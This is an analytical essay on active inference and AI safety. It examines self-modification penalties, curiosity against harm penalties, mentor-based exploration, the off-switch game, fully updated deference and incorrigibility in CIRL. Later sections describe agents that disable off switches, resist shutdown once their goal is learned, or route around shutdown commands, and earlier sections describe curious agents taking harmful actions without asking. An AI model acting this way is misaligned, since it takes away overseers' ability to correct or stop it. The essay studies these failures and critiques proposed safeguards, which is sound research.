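An agent that could rewrite its own model would be uncertain about what it would become. In *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026), a peer-reviewed paper accepted by the AGI-26 conference, independent researcher Trevor Buteau argues that this uncertainty would deter an active inference agent from changing itself radically. He is responding to the fear that an AI could become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, with each improvement helping it make the next. He says such an agent would hold back because "understanding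 what it would become costs more than becoming it".

In Buteau's argument, the agent treats a change to itself as one more action and scores it with expected free energy. To do that, it has to predict what its successor would observe. An exact prediction would require simulating the whole successor, which the agent lacks the resources to do, so it estimates from its current model. The estimate gets worse as the change gets larger. Buteau counts the resulting uncertainty as ambiguity, which makes the change less attractive.

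He measures the size of a change by the Fisher–Rao distance. For two lists of probabilities, p and q, this is

d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

Raising a sensor's reliability from 90% to 99%, for example, is a distance of 0.44. His main theorem is that

G(change) − G(no change) ≥ C d_A² + C_risk d²

where d_A is the change in the part of the model that links states to observations, and d is the change in the whole model, which also includes its preferences, its initial beliefs and its account of how actions affect states. C and C_risk are positive constants. The first term is the extra ambiguity. The second is extra risk, which arises because a changed successor would act differently and the current agent judges the results by its current preferences. Doubling the size of a change quadruples the minimum penalty.

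Buteau's second theorem covers a series of changes. The original agent has to predict every successor from its own model, so if it takes ten equal steps in the same direction, the last successor is ten times as far away as the first and its minimum ambiguity is 100 times as large. The minimum total ambiguity for all ten steps is 385 times the minimum for the first step.

The argument has four main assumptions:

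- The agent uses expected free energy to evaluate changes to itself, and also to decide how much effort to spend on predicting them.
- It cannot afford to simulate its successor exactly.
- Changing the model changes the agent's behaviour at least in proportion. Only the risk term needs this.
- The agent's observations can reveal the parts of the model that have changed.

The combined theorem also requires that the agent expect outcomes close to those it prefers, and that the successor's observations be at least as noisy as the current agent's. The second condition excludes improvements in perception, which a self-improving agent would presumably want early on. Buteau acknowledges that the total penalty is not guaranteed when perception improves.

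### What the simulations tested

Buteau checked the mathematics on randomly generated models with 3 to 12 hidden states. The ambiguity measure grew roughly as the square of the distance, as the theorem predicts, with exponents between 2.01 and 2.08. Over ten steps in one direction, the cumulative total grew as the number of steps to the power 2.6, approaching the predicted 3.

The first result is less informative than it seems. The simulations measured the divergence between the old and new observation probabilities, and for small changes any such divergence grows with the square of the size of the change. The simulations confirm this relationship, but they don't show that an agent would be as uncertain about its successor as the theorem requires.

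The risk penalties were small. A large change in preferences added 0.0068 nats of risk on average, and large changes to the other parts of the model added amounts too small to distinguish from simulation noise. One supervisor's answer at the valve is worth 0.37 nats, about 54 times the penalty for the change in preferences. The simulated agents planned only two steps ahead and their preferences were not scaled to represent anything important, so a real agent might face a much larger penalty, though the experiment gives no reason to expect one.

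Buteau acknowledges other limits. The theorems do not make an agent aligned. An agent with bad preferences would resist improvement as much as one with good preferences would resist corruption, so any correction would have to come from outside. An agent that expected to fail by its own standards would have much less reason to avoid radical change. In the simulations, such an agent could reduce its expected risk by 100 to 400 times as much as one that was doing well. The theorems also don't apply to today's deep learning systems, which do not evaluate changes to themselves in this way. Buteau also did not test whether an agent that foresees these penalties would avoid the changes.

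### The sign of the information term

The most serious difficulty is in the step that turns uncertainty about the successor into a cost. Let m stand for the successor's parameters and P̂ for the agent's prediction averaged over the values m might have. Buteau splits the entropy of that prediction into two parts:

H[P̂(o|s)] = E[H(P_m(o|s))] + I(o; m|s)

Buteau counts two kinds of uncertainty as costs. The first is the noise that would remain if the agent knew exactly what its successor was like. The second is the information that an observation would provide about the successor, and his penalty for changes in perception comes entirely from this part. But the agent could reduce this second kind of uncertainty by making the change and seeing what happened, and the standard score rewards such information as novelty. Friston and colleagues and Nuijten and de Vries all write expected free energy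 as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty.

Those two papers define ambiguity slightly differently, but Buteau's penalty disappears under both definitions. Friston and colleagues include both parts of the entropy in ambiguity, as Buteau does, but they subtract the novelty, which cancels the second part. Nuijten and de Vries calculate ambiguity as if the parameters were known, so the information appears only as a benefit. The penalty also disappears under Buteau's own description of the agent, which includes the successor's parameters in the hidden state. Ambiguity is the noise that remains when the hidden state is known, so it contains only the first part of the entropy.

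Suppose the agent at the valve has a sensor that is right 90% of the time. The agent could rewrite the way it reads the sensor, but the new version is equally likely to report the valve correctly or to swap "safe" and "unsafe", and the agent can't tell which it would do. Under Buteau's accounting, the change raises the ambiguity from 0.33 nats to 0.69, a penalty of 0.37. Under the standard score, the change also brings 0.37 nats of novelty, so it scores the same as leaving the sensor reading alone, even though the agent could learn nothing about the valve from the new version's reading alone.

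If the agent already knows that the valve is safe and has no preference between the two readings, it has nothing to learn from its current sensor. It would still gain 0.37 nats from the rewritten sensor by learning which way round it works, so curiosity favours the change. In such a case, reversing the sign turns Buteau's minimum penalty into a minimum attraction that grows with the size of the change. An agent curious about itself would then have a reason to try radical changes before modest ones.

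The risk term would still penalize any change that led to outcomes the agent disliked, and strong preferences could outweigh the attraction. The attraction would also fade as the agent learned what it had become. It exists only if the agent expects to learn from its successor's observations, which requires it to count the successor's knowledge as its own.

The penalty is doubtful for another reason, whichever sign is right. An agent that rewrites its observation probabilities chooses the new numbers, so it may know them exactly. It might still be unable to work out everything its successor would think and do with them, but Buteau's ambiguity term depends only on the numbers. If the agent knows them, the information term is zero and adds neither a penalty nor an attraction to the change.

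These objections come from analysing the formulas, and no experiment has yet confirmed them. Buteau proposes a suitable test, in which an agent chooses among ready-made successors at different distances from itself. His theory predicts that the agent will avoid the distant ones. If the standard score accounts for novelty correctly, an agent that is unsure of the distant successors' parameters and has little at stake should sometimes prefer them.

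A designer could give an agent Buteau's penalty by averaging over the unknown parameters when calculating ambiguity and leaving novelty out of the score. The agent would then avoid uncertainty about its own model. But novelty is what would lead the agent at the valve to find out that its supervisors were right only 60% of the time, so leaving it out would weaken the case that curiosity makes an agent correct itself.

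## Whether preferences keep curiosity away from dangerous experiments

Fading curiosity limits how long an agent experiments, but a single experiment can do serious harm, so the agent's preferences have to prevent that harm. Da Costa and colleagues expect the risk term to steer an agent away from outcomes it disprefers, even while it explores. But expected free energy adds information and harm together in the same unit, so enough information can outweigh any finite harm.

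### The price of harm in nats

At the valve, let h be the penalty for harm and β the curiosity weight. Opening the valve scores 0.5h − 0.693β, asking the supervisor scores 0.1 − 0.368β, and waiting scores 0. Once β exceeds 0.27, asking beats waiting, and the agent opens the valve without asking if

h < 0.2 + 0.65β

With the standard weight of 1, this happens when the penalty for harm is below 0.85. With a penalty of 5, it happens when the weight exceeds about 7.4.

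*Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) calls the weight on curiosity an exchange rate between knowledge and goals. The weight also acts as a temperature, because raising it in effect flattens the agent's preferences. At a weight of 7.4, those preferences make harm about half as probable as an uneventful outcome, compared with 1/148 as probable at the standard weight.

The agent becomes less careful well before the weight reaches 7.4. Suppose the penalty for harm is 5, and the agent can keep asking independent supervisors who are right 90% of the time. It still looks one step ahead.

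| Curiosity weight | What the agent does | Runs in which it opens an unsafe valve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Waits | 0% |
| 0.5 | Asks once, then leaves the valve alone | 0% |
| 1 | Asks until one answer leads by two | 0.6% |
| 3 | Opens the valve as soon as "safe" leads by one | 5.5% |
| 8 | Opens the valve without asking | 50% |

A little curiosity gives the agent a reason to ask. More curiosity makes it settle for fewer answers, because opening the valve always reveals more than another opinion would. (Opening a safe valve brings no reward in this version, so the agents in the first two rows lose nothing by leaving it shut.)

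A penalty that deters the agent from opening one valve may not deter it from an experiment that reveals many things at once. At the standard weight, the agent would accept certain harm with a penalty of 5 to learn the condition of eight independent valves, which amounts to 5.5 nats. Even a penalty of 1,000 would be outweighed by about 18,000 of the medical records in the earlier example, which yield 0.056 nats each.

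If the agent's questions are fixed in advance, there is a limit to how much it can expect to learn, so the designer can set a penalty for harm that outweighs the value of any experiment. For an agent with a million independent yes-or-no questions, a penalty above 693,000 rules out any experiment certain to do harm. To rule out every experiment with a 1% chance of harm, the penalty has to exceed 69 million. With a penalty that large, even a one-in-a-million chance of harm carries an expected penalty of 69, and an agent that could not reduce the danger any further would refuse almost all useful work.

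The First Law in Da Costa and colleagues' sketch is also a soft preference, so the risk term tolerates gambles with the safety of the person the agent is protecting. Suppose the preferred probability of an outcome falls by a factor of e for each nat of harm, and the agent must choose between an action that causes exactly 2 nats of harm and one that causes 1.5 or 3 with equal probability. The second causes more harm on average, 2.25 nats, but the risk term subtracts 0.69 for its unpredictability. That gives it a lower risk score, 1.56 against 2, so the agent chooses it.

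### Limits that information cannot outweigh

A designer could try to rule out harm by giving it a probability of zero under the preferences. Its penalty would then be infinite, and so would the score of every action with any chance of causing it. If every available action carried some risk, however small, reckless and careful actions would get the same score.

A hard constraint avoids this by ruling out forbidden actions before the agent compares scores. *Guardian* (2025), a proposal for reinforcement learning, uses an external rule that marks each action in each state as permissible or not. The agent then explores freely among the permissible actions.

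If such a rule forbids opening the valve while the agent puts the chance that it is unsafe above 2%, the agent has to wait until "safe" leads by two answers, which lowers that chance to 1.2%. Even with a weight of 8, the agent opens an unsafe valve in only about 0.6% of runs. A larger weight would not raise that figure noticeably, because extra curiosity can only make the agent ask more questions.

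*Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (2021) builds a similar limit into the free energy. The designer caps the probability of violating a constraint, and the method enforces the cap with a Lagrange multiplier, in effect a penalty that adjusts until the agent meets the cap. A fixed penalty cannot enforce the cap for every curiosity weight. To make the agent at the valve wait for a second "safe" answer, the penalty for harm must be at least 2.8 when the curiosity weight is 1 and at least 15.3 when it is 8.

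Curiosity can even make a hard constraint more useful by helping the agent find more policies that satisfy it. *ActSafe* (Sukhija et al., 2024) presents an agent that keeps track of all the models of its world that still fit the data. The agent judges each policy's safety by the worst case among these models and excludes any policy it cannot show to be within the safety limit. From the remaining policies, it picks the one whose trajectory it is most uncertain about. What it learns rules out some of the models, which lets it show that more policies are safe and try those next. After a set number of episodes, it stops exploring and pursues reward.

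As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this agent stays within its limit while it learns. The proof assumes that the designer supplies at least one safe policy to start from, that the agent knows how much each outcome counts toward that limit, and that the set of models it considers reliably includes the true one. A practical version of the agent violated constraints much less often than competing methods on standard benchmarks, including some that required it to work from camera images.

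*Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) proposes adjusting curiosity and caution together. When the agent's uncertainties are entangled with one another, it gives more weight to information but also tightens its safety limit, so it has to learn through conservative, diagnostic actions. It returns to its task as the uncertainty clears. The paper uses an autonomous vehicle as its example. In the valve case, the same approach would make the agent more inclined to ask and less free to open the valve the less it knew.

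### How much curiosity is enough

Less curiosity is safer at the valve, but an agent with too little may never find out what it needs to know. In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) ask how much it needs. Their agent repeatedly chooses a query x, such as a place to take a measurement, and observes a result y. It picks the query with the highest value of

β I(s; y) − E[h(y)]

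I(s; y) is the information the result y is expected to give about an unknown s. The cost h(y) is never negative. It stands in for regret, the amount by which an outcome falls short of the best one, because the agent usually does not know the true regret.

Li and colleagues call curiosity sufficient if, at every step,

β ≥ minₓ E[h(y)] / I(s; y)

This means at least one query offers information worth its expected cost. At the valve, the ratio of cost to information is 0.27 for asking and 3.6 for opening, so a weight of 0.27 is sufficient at the start. A weight of 8 is also sufficient, but it makes the agent open the valve at once, so the condition doesn't ensure that the agent will choose a harmless query.

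The required weight also rises as the agent learns. After two answers of "unsafe", another answer would yield only 0.02 nats, so the weight would have to be 4.8 for asking to be worthwhile. After three, it would have to be 42. Any fixed weight eventually becomes too small, unless the agent can find information without a penalty.

Their first theorem concerns learning. Let w be the total probability the agent gives to wrong hypotheses, and H₀ the entropy of its starting belief. If curiosity is sufficient, the theorem states that the expected value of w is at most ε after

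T ≥ βH₀ / (Aε)

steps, where β is the largest weight used. A measures how much more cost the wrong hypotheses predict than the true one, at the step where this difference is smallest. A higher weight increases the number of steps, so the theorem favours enough curiosity and no more.

The proof bounds the average of w over all T steps, so w must be small at some step but not necessarily at the last. It also sums the information gains that the agent would predict, and the total can be larger when one particular hypothesis is true. Dividing H₀ in the bound by the agent's initial probability for the true hypothesis corrects both problems. (Bayesian updating on data from the true hypothesis never increases the expected probability of the wrong ones.) For the valve, this division doubles the number of steps.

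The condition on A is a more serious limitation for safety. If the valve is safe, the penalty for opening it is 5 under the wrong hypothesis and 0 under the true one, so A is 5. If the valve is unsafe, A is −5 and the theorem gives no guarantee, so it does not cover an agent whose world is more dangerous than the agent expects. It also does not cover learning from supervisors, because the penalty for asking is 0.1 whichever hypothesis is true, which makes A zero. The agent does learn from their answers, but this does not follow from the theorem.

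### Regret and the wrong objective

The second theorem bounds the total regret R over T steps when the agent is searching for the best value of an unknown smooth function:

R ≤ βρ + L(√ζ + √(2/π))√(CTρ) + ΣBₜ

Here ρ is the most information that T queries could yield, and L measures how sharply regret changes with the outcome. ζ depends on the desired confidence in the bound, and C depends on the measurement noise. Bₜ is the largest possible error in the stand-in cost at step t. The first term accounts for regret from curiosity and the second for regret from uncertainty. Li and colleagues use "no-regret" optimisation to mean that the total regret is bounded.

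The third term is harder to control. A constant error of 0.1 in the stand-in would add 100 to the bound after 1,000 steps and 1,000 after 10,000 steps. More curiosity about the function does not reduce this term, because the agent is learning how the world behaves while judging the results by the wrong standard. The total stops growing only if the stand-in improves.

Even a good regret bound is a weak safeguard. It limits total regret, not the loss at any single step, so an agent could cause an accident with a loss of 5 and still satisfy the theorem if its total regret stayed within the bound. The theorem also assumes that similar outcomes have similar regret, which fits gradual losses of efficiency better than sudden failures, such as a burst pipe.

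Li and colleagues tested the theorems in two simple simulations, each run with five random seeds. In the first, the agent had to work out which of six hidden states it faced, and only one of its four actions gave clearly different readings in different states. They tried curiosity weights of 2, 0.8 and 0.05 and found that the agent needed enough curiosity to settle on the true state. It learned faster with a better starting belief. When expected cost was lower under the wrong hypotheses than under the true one, A was negative and learning stalled.

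In the second simulation, the agent looked for the highest point of a wavy curve, with curiosity weights from 0.3 to 6. Among weights that gave sufficient curiosity, lower ones led to less regret, because the more curious agents spent queries on points that were informative but poor. Li and colleagues also gave some agents a biased stand-in cost, and regret grew the longer the bias lasted. At full strength, the bias was severe enough to reverse the ranking of outcomes, so the agent preferred lower points on the curve. The ranking stayed reversed for about 35 steps when the bias faded slowly and about three when it faded quickly.

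They then simulated an agent that monitored a chemical plume by choosing sensor positions, with a penalty of 1 whenever a reading exceeded the sensor's limit. In three separate tasks, the agent had to locate the source among 400 possible positions, estimate the wind, and find out which of six sources were active. The readings were less informative about the unknowns in each successive task, so the agent needed a larger weight on curiosity. Too large a weight made it explore so much that its estimates got worse.

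The plume experiment comes closest of these to being dangerous, but the only danger is a saturated sensor. Li and colleagues discuss the errors in the agent's estimates but not how often it exceeded the limit. At a weight of 1, a reading certain to exceed the limit would still be worth taking if it yielded one nat more than a permitted reading. The agent begins the location task with 6 nats to learn, so it could well face such a choice.

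The power-grid experiment tested the stand-in cost on a more realistic problem. The agent had to place energy equipment on a small simulated network, balancing fairness of supply, cost, coverage of priority areas and resilience. When the stand-in gave coverage a weight of 10 instead of the true preference's 2, regret grew roughly in a straight line. When the agent learned what a decision-maker wanted from comparisons between pairs of outcomes, the stand-in converged and regret levelled off. In tests with the true preference and curiosity weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, regret stabilised only if curiosity was sufficient. Beyond that point, a larger weight caused more regret before it stabilised.

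### Adjusting the weight automatically

No single weight on curiosity suits every task. In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li and colleagues found that the best fixed weight was 0.1 for locating a source, 0 for sending a response team where errors mattered more in some places than in others, and 5 for choosing which of several sources to repair. The score in these tasks already counted how much a reading would improve the later decision, so the weight of 0 fits the view that an agent may not need curiosity if it can value information for its usefulness.

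One proposed schedule sets the weight during the task. One part estimates the ratio of expected cost to information among the informative queries, and the other reduces the weight as the agent's uncertainty falls. The schedule came within 5% of the best result in 44% of the settings tested, compared with 20% for fixed weights.

This would be a risky way to govern dangerous experiments. If opening the valve were the only informative action and the penalty for harm were 5, the first part would set the weight at 3.6, exactly enough for the information to offset the expected harm. With a penalty of 500, the weight would be 361, again just enough to offset the harm. The schedule raises curiosity to match the penalty, so a larger penalty gives no extra protection. Li and colleagues include an upper limit on the weight, and for hazardous work the designer would have to account for harm when choosing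 that limit.

Adjusting the preferences instead has its own drawback, because the agent may learn less. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four agents that had to find their way through a grid. Agents that preferred a series of intermediate states on the way to the goal performed best, but they learned less about the effects of their actions. Detailed preferences can therefore keep an agent away from unnecessary experiments but leave it with a poorer model for predicting harm.

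### Dangers missing from the model

The penalty for harm and the limits described above work only if someone has foreseen the danger. Suppose a lever has two harmless effects that the agent knows about, and each pull carries a penalty of 0.01. Each pull also has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that is missing from the agent's model. At the standard weight, the agent pulls the lever about 48 times before the novelty of another pull falls below the penalty, and the chance of disaster by then is 38%. At a weight of 8, it pulls about 400 times, and the chance is 98%. Strengthening the agent's preference against disaster would make no difference, because the agent gives disaster a probability of zero.

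The agent does much better if its model includes the danger. Suppose it treats every probability of harm as equally plausible, which gives the first pull a 50% chance of causing harm. The pull then offers 0.19 nats of novelty, and the agent avoids it if its preference against the harm is stronger than about 0.39 nats.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem about agents that must keep trying everything applies to any event, not only the agent's own destruction. Its strong form shows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops meeting recognisable situations in which it could bring about the event with at least some fixed probability.

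The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to try some plan, but tries it only nine times. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt, then give the highest possible reward forever. The agent would see no difference between the two, so it would never make the tenth attempt there either. This contradicts the guarantee that it eventually acts as well as possible in every computable environment.

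One of the paper's authors remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. An agent with the theorem's guarantee could not leave the question unresolved.

An active inference agent can, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the lever example shows that it may still take a considerable risk first. If a designer modified the agent to guarantee that it would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, the theorem would apply, whatever formula the agent used to choose actions. Sufficient curiosity is a weaker requirement because it needs only one worthwhile query at each step and does not make the agent try everything.

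### Handing exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' alternative, Mentee, leaves the exploring to a mentor. At each step, the probability that it hands over control is

Σₘ Σₖ [1 / (m²(m + 1))] min(1, ηVₘ,ₖ / m)

Here m is the length of a possible spell of mentoring, and k is how many steps ago that spell could have begun, from 0 to m − 1. Vₘ,ₖ is the information Mentee expected, at that earlier point, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. It covers both the environment and the mentor's behavior. The designer sets η, and a larger value makes Mentee defer more readily. The fractions in front add up to one, and single-step spells account for half.

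The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor falls to zero. If it exceeded some fixed level infinitely often, Mentee would gain infinite information, which is impossible because it begins with finite entropy. By the time this probability nears zero, Mentee can predict what would happen if it let the mentor act, which is why it can match the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee let the mentor act in only about 7% of steps, whereas the agents that explored on their own kept exploring until they fell into traps.

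Mentee calculates information gain in much the same way as an active inference agent calculates its curiosity term, but uses it to decide when to hand control to the supervisor. If an active inference agent expects to learn a lot from opening the valve, it has a reason to open it, whereas Mentee would have a reason to let the supervisor operate the plant. Adding a mentor would not protect an active inference agent in the same way if the agent kept the curiosity term in its own score, because it would still experiment whenever it was in control. To reproduce Mentee's behaviour, the designer would have to set the curiosity weight to zero for the agent's own actions and use information gain only to decide when to defer.

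The guarantee holds only if Mentee initially gives some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's actual way of behaving. Cohen and colleagues also warn that Mentee could destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalised badly from what it had learned. They think blocking dangerous actions would be better when a mentor can recognise them as they arise. But a mentor may avoid a complicated danger only because nobody would think to try it, and may be unable to recognise it when an agent does.

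Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that some such limits are unavoidable. They measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds. A risk of 0.1% per round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. They show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class of policies simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, falls towards zero.

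*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. It compares the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place, so falling into a trap counts against the agent. Under the standard in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, a trapped agent counts as successful once it does as well as anyone could from inside the trap. Plaut and colleagues prove that their agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking for help both fall to zero.

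These agents ask for help when a situation is unlike those they have met before, and they assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. This gives them some protection that expected information gain cannot provide. After 48 pulls, the agent at the lever expects to learn little more, because its model doesn't include the possibility of a disaster. If the lever were moved to a different machine, a measure of similarity could prompt the agent to ask for help before pulling it again, even with that possibility still missing from its model.

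## Whether the agent asks people and accepts correction

An agent that asks people for help still has to decide what to do with the answer, which may be an instruction to stop. Alignment researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or switch it off. Some defenders of built-in curiosity expect it to make agents corrigible, because people know things that a curious agent would try to find out. The opposing worry is that an agent could learn everything people have to tell it and then carry on regardless.

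### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard argument that uncertainty can lead an agent to accept being switched off. The agent wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. When considering an action, it has three options. It can act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch and going ahead. It can announce the action and wait, so the person can allow it or switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

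Suppose the action is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3, or 0. If the person knows whether the action is good or bad and vetoes it only when it is bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. The agent therefore waits, and it has a reason to keep the switch working, because the person would use it only to stop a bad action.

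Let U be the worth of the action. With a person who always decides correctly, the incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected payoff. Here, the information is the person's decision.

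The incentive to wait shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 1.95 and waiting 1.98, so it stops deferring if the interruption takes 0.05 off the value of waiting. The incentive also shrinks with confidence when the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the incentive is 0.083. Halving the standard deviation cuts it to 0.004.

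People also make mistakes, which weakens the incentive further:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.59 |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.78 |

With the fallible person, the agent prefers to act without asking once it is more than about 93% confident, even if asking carries no penalty. This is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

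A designer could make the agent less confident than its evidence justifies, but the agent would then wait when it should act. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because an agent that is too certain may resist a person it considers irrational, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

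Even a perfectly rational person may veto a good action if she knows less than the agent. Suppose the agent has seen a test result that makes it 99% sure the action is good, while the person still thinks the action is equally likely to be good or bad. She expects it to be worth −0.5 and would veto it, so the agent expects 0 from waiting and 1.95 from acting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies games of this kind and finds that agents may avoid shutdown even though they want what the person wants. Showing her the test result would remove the problem in this example, but an agent can't always share what it knows in a form that people can check.

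### What curiosity adds to the decision

An active inference agent would add the value of information to these figures. Suppose that the payoffs are log preferences and that the agent will see the result if it acts. If the person is always right, curiosity makes no difference to whether the agent defers to her. When the agent is 60% confident that the action is good, it can learn 0.67 nats about whether it is, either from her decision or from the result. At 99% confidence it can learn only 0.06 nats, again by either route, so it still stops deferring because of the 0.05 penalty for interruption.

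When the person is fallible, curiosity can count against waiting. If the agent is 90% confident that the action is good, waiting scores 1.59 and acting scores 1.50, so an agent without curiosity waits. A curious agent adds the information it expects to gain, which is 0.33 nats from acting but only 0.20 from waiting. Waiting yields less because there is an 18% chance that the person vetoes the action, which would leave the agent thinking it equally likely to have been good or bad, with no way to find out. The totals are 1.83 for acting and 1.79 for waiting, so the curious agent acts without asking.

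Curiosity does favour asking when the agent will not see the result of acting, perhaps because the harm would appear years later or in a place where it has no sensors. The agent can then learn only from the person's decision. If the agent is 99% confident and the person is always right, the 0.06 nats of information from that decision outweigh the penalty for interrupting them, so waiting scores 1.99 and acting scores 1.95.

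One experiment shows that curiosity alone does not lead an agent to choose a safe way of learning over a harmful one. In *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019), Noor Sajid and her co-authors simulated agents on a frozen lake of nine squares, with a goal in one of two squares and a hole in the other. Finding either one reveals where both are. An agent that preferred the goal and was averse to the hole reached the goal nearly every time. An agent with curiosity but no preferences reached the goal about half the time and otherwise fell into the hole.

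### Learning enough to stop deferring

The off-switch game also assumes that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference therefore depends on how the agent can get information, as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty. In the example at 60% confidence, asking is worth 1.15 after a penalty of 0.05 for the interruption. If the agent could learn the same thing from the person's messages with a penalty of 0.01, disabling the switch and reading them would be worth 1.19.

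That agent would still end up doing what she wanted, because what it learned would be true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised a more serious problem in *Problem of fully updated deference*. An agent that is uncertain about its goal has some rule for working out the goal from evidence, and the rule may be wrong. Once the agent has gathered all the evidence it can, it will pursue whatever goal the rule produces and have no further reason to defer to anyone. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

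*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People who try to switch it off can point out that it does not know the colour. The AI asks them, learns that it is red, and goes ahead with filling the universe with red paperclips.

Suppose the agent has narrowed its goal down to two equally likely possibilities, and that satisfying the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Guessing is then worth 0.5. If people would achieve something the agent values at 0.7 after switching it off, it prefers being switched off to guessing. But staying on, finding out which possibility is right and then acting is worth nearly 1, so the agent resists being switched off.

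The MIRI article considers two ways a designer could try to prevent this by making the goal impossible to learn, and in both the agent still prefers its own plan. In the first, nothing people do is evidence about the goal, so the agent has no reason to defer to them. In the second, people's actions serve every remaining candidate goal fairly well and so reveal little about which one is right, but a capable agent could probably find actions that serve all of them better.

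Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, replied to Alexander that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. He added that if the agent ended up with a goal that was 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. He also pointed out that staying on to gather information is itself an action, so an agent that is unsure what people want should ask permission for that too, unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

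Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answered that an agent stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that by then, any rule people currently know how to write will have led the agent far from human values. He added that an agent with a perfect rule would not need correction, which is different from being willing to accept it.

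Alexander thinks the crux is whether the agent's model of human values can be wrong in a way that no evidence could correct. If it can't, Russell's replies succeed. But they do not help if the model excludes the true values, which is the main case in which designers would want an off switch.

Curiosity makes the agent stop deferring to people sooner. Suppose the agent keeps facing the same decision and the person is right 90% of the time. One approval raises its confidence from 60% to 93%, the point at which it is indifferent between asking and not asking, and a second approval takes it past that point. If it also sees the result of the approved action, it becomes certain immediately. An agent rewarded for learning what people want will look for such evidence sooner than one without that reward.

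### Errors the agent does not suspect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes what happens when the agent's goal contains a programming mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent infers a person's reward from her actions.

In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has and advises the agent. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the agent count the −50 as +54. An agent with the error takes the risky action whatever she says, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. It therefore causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which subtracts 2.5 from the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other cases add less than 2 to the average, and it is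 negative whatever advice she gives.

Adding a shutdown command after the first step makes no difference, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it. If programmers hard-code the agent to obey, the person can recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it ignores her, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can reach the same outcome without passing through the state where the command works, it does. It assumes that people sometimes give orders at random, so it expects avoiding that state to be safer.

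Carey also considered rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would have received by continuing makes it indifferent, so trivial details determine its behaviour. It lets people press the button if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its total reward. If it can use the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button.

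Curiosity doesn't correct the sign error, because the agent is certain its reward function is right and so expects to learn nothing by checking. A little doubt would have a large effect. Suppose the agent thought there was a 10% chance that the sign was wrong, and that people gave random orders 1% of the time, half of them orders to shut down. An order to shut down would then raise its probability that continuing would be disastrous from 5% to 91%, and it would obey.

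This supports Russell's advice to leave room for doubt, but designers would have to foresee what the agent should doubt. Carey argues that reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable, so a real agent would use shortcuts that could contain mistakes. In another of his examples, a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the agent's code treats the two as the same and always performs the worse one. The agent predicts her choices perfectly, so checking its predictions against her behaviour would not reveal the fault.

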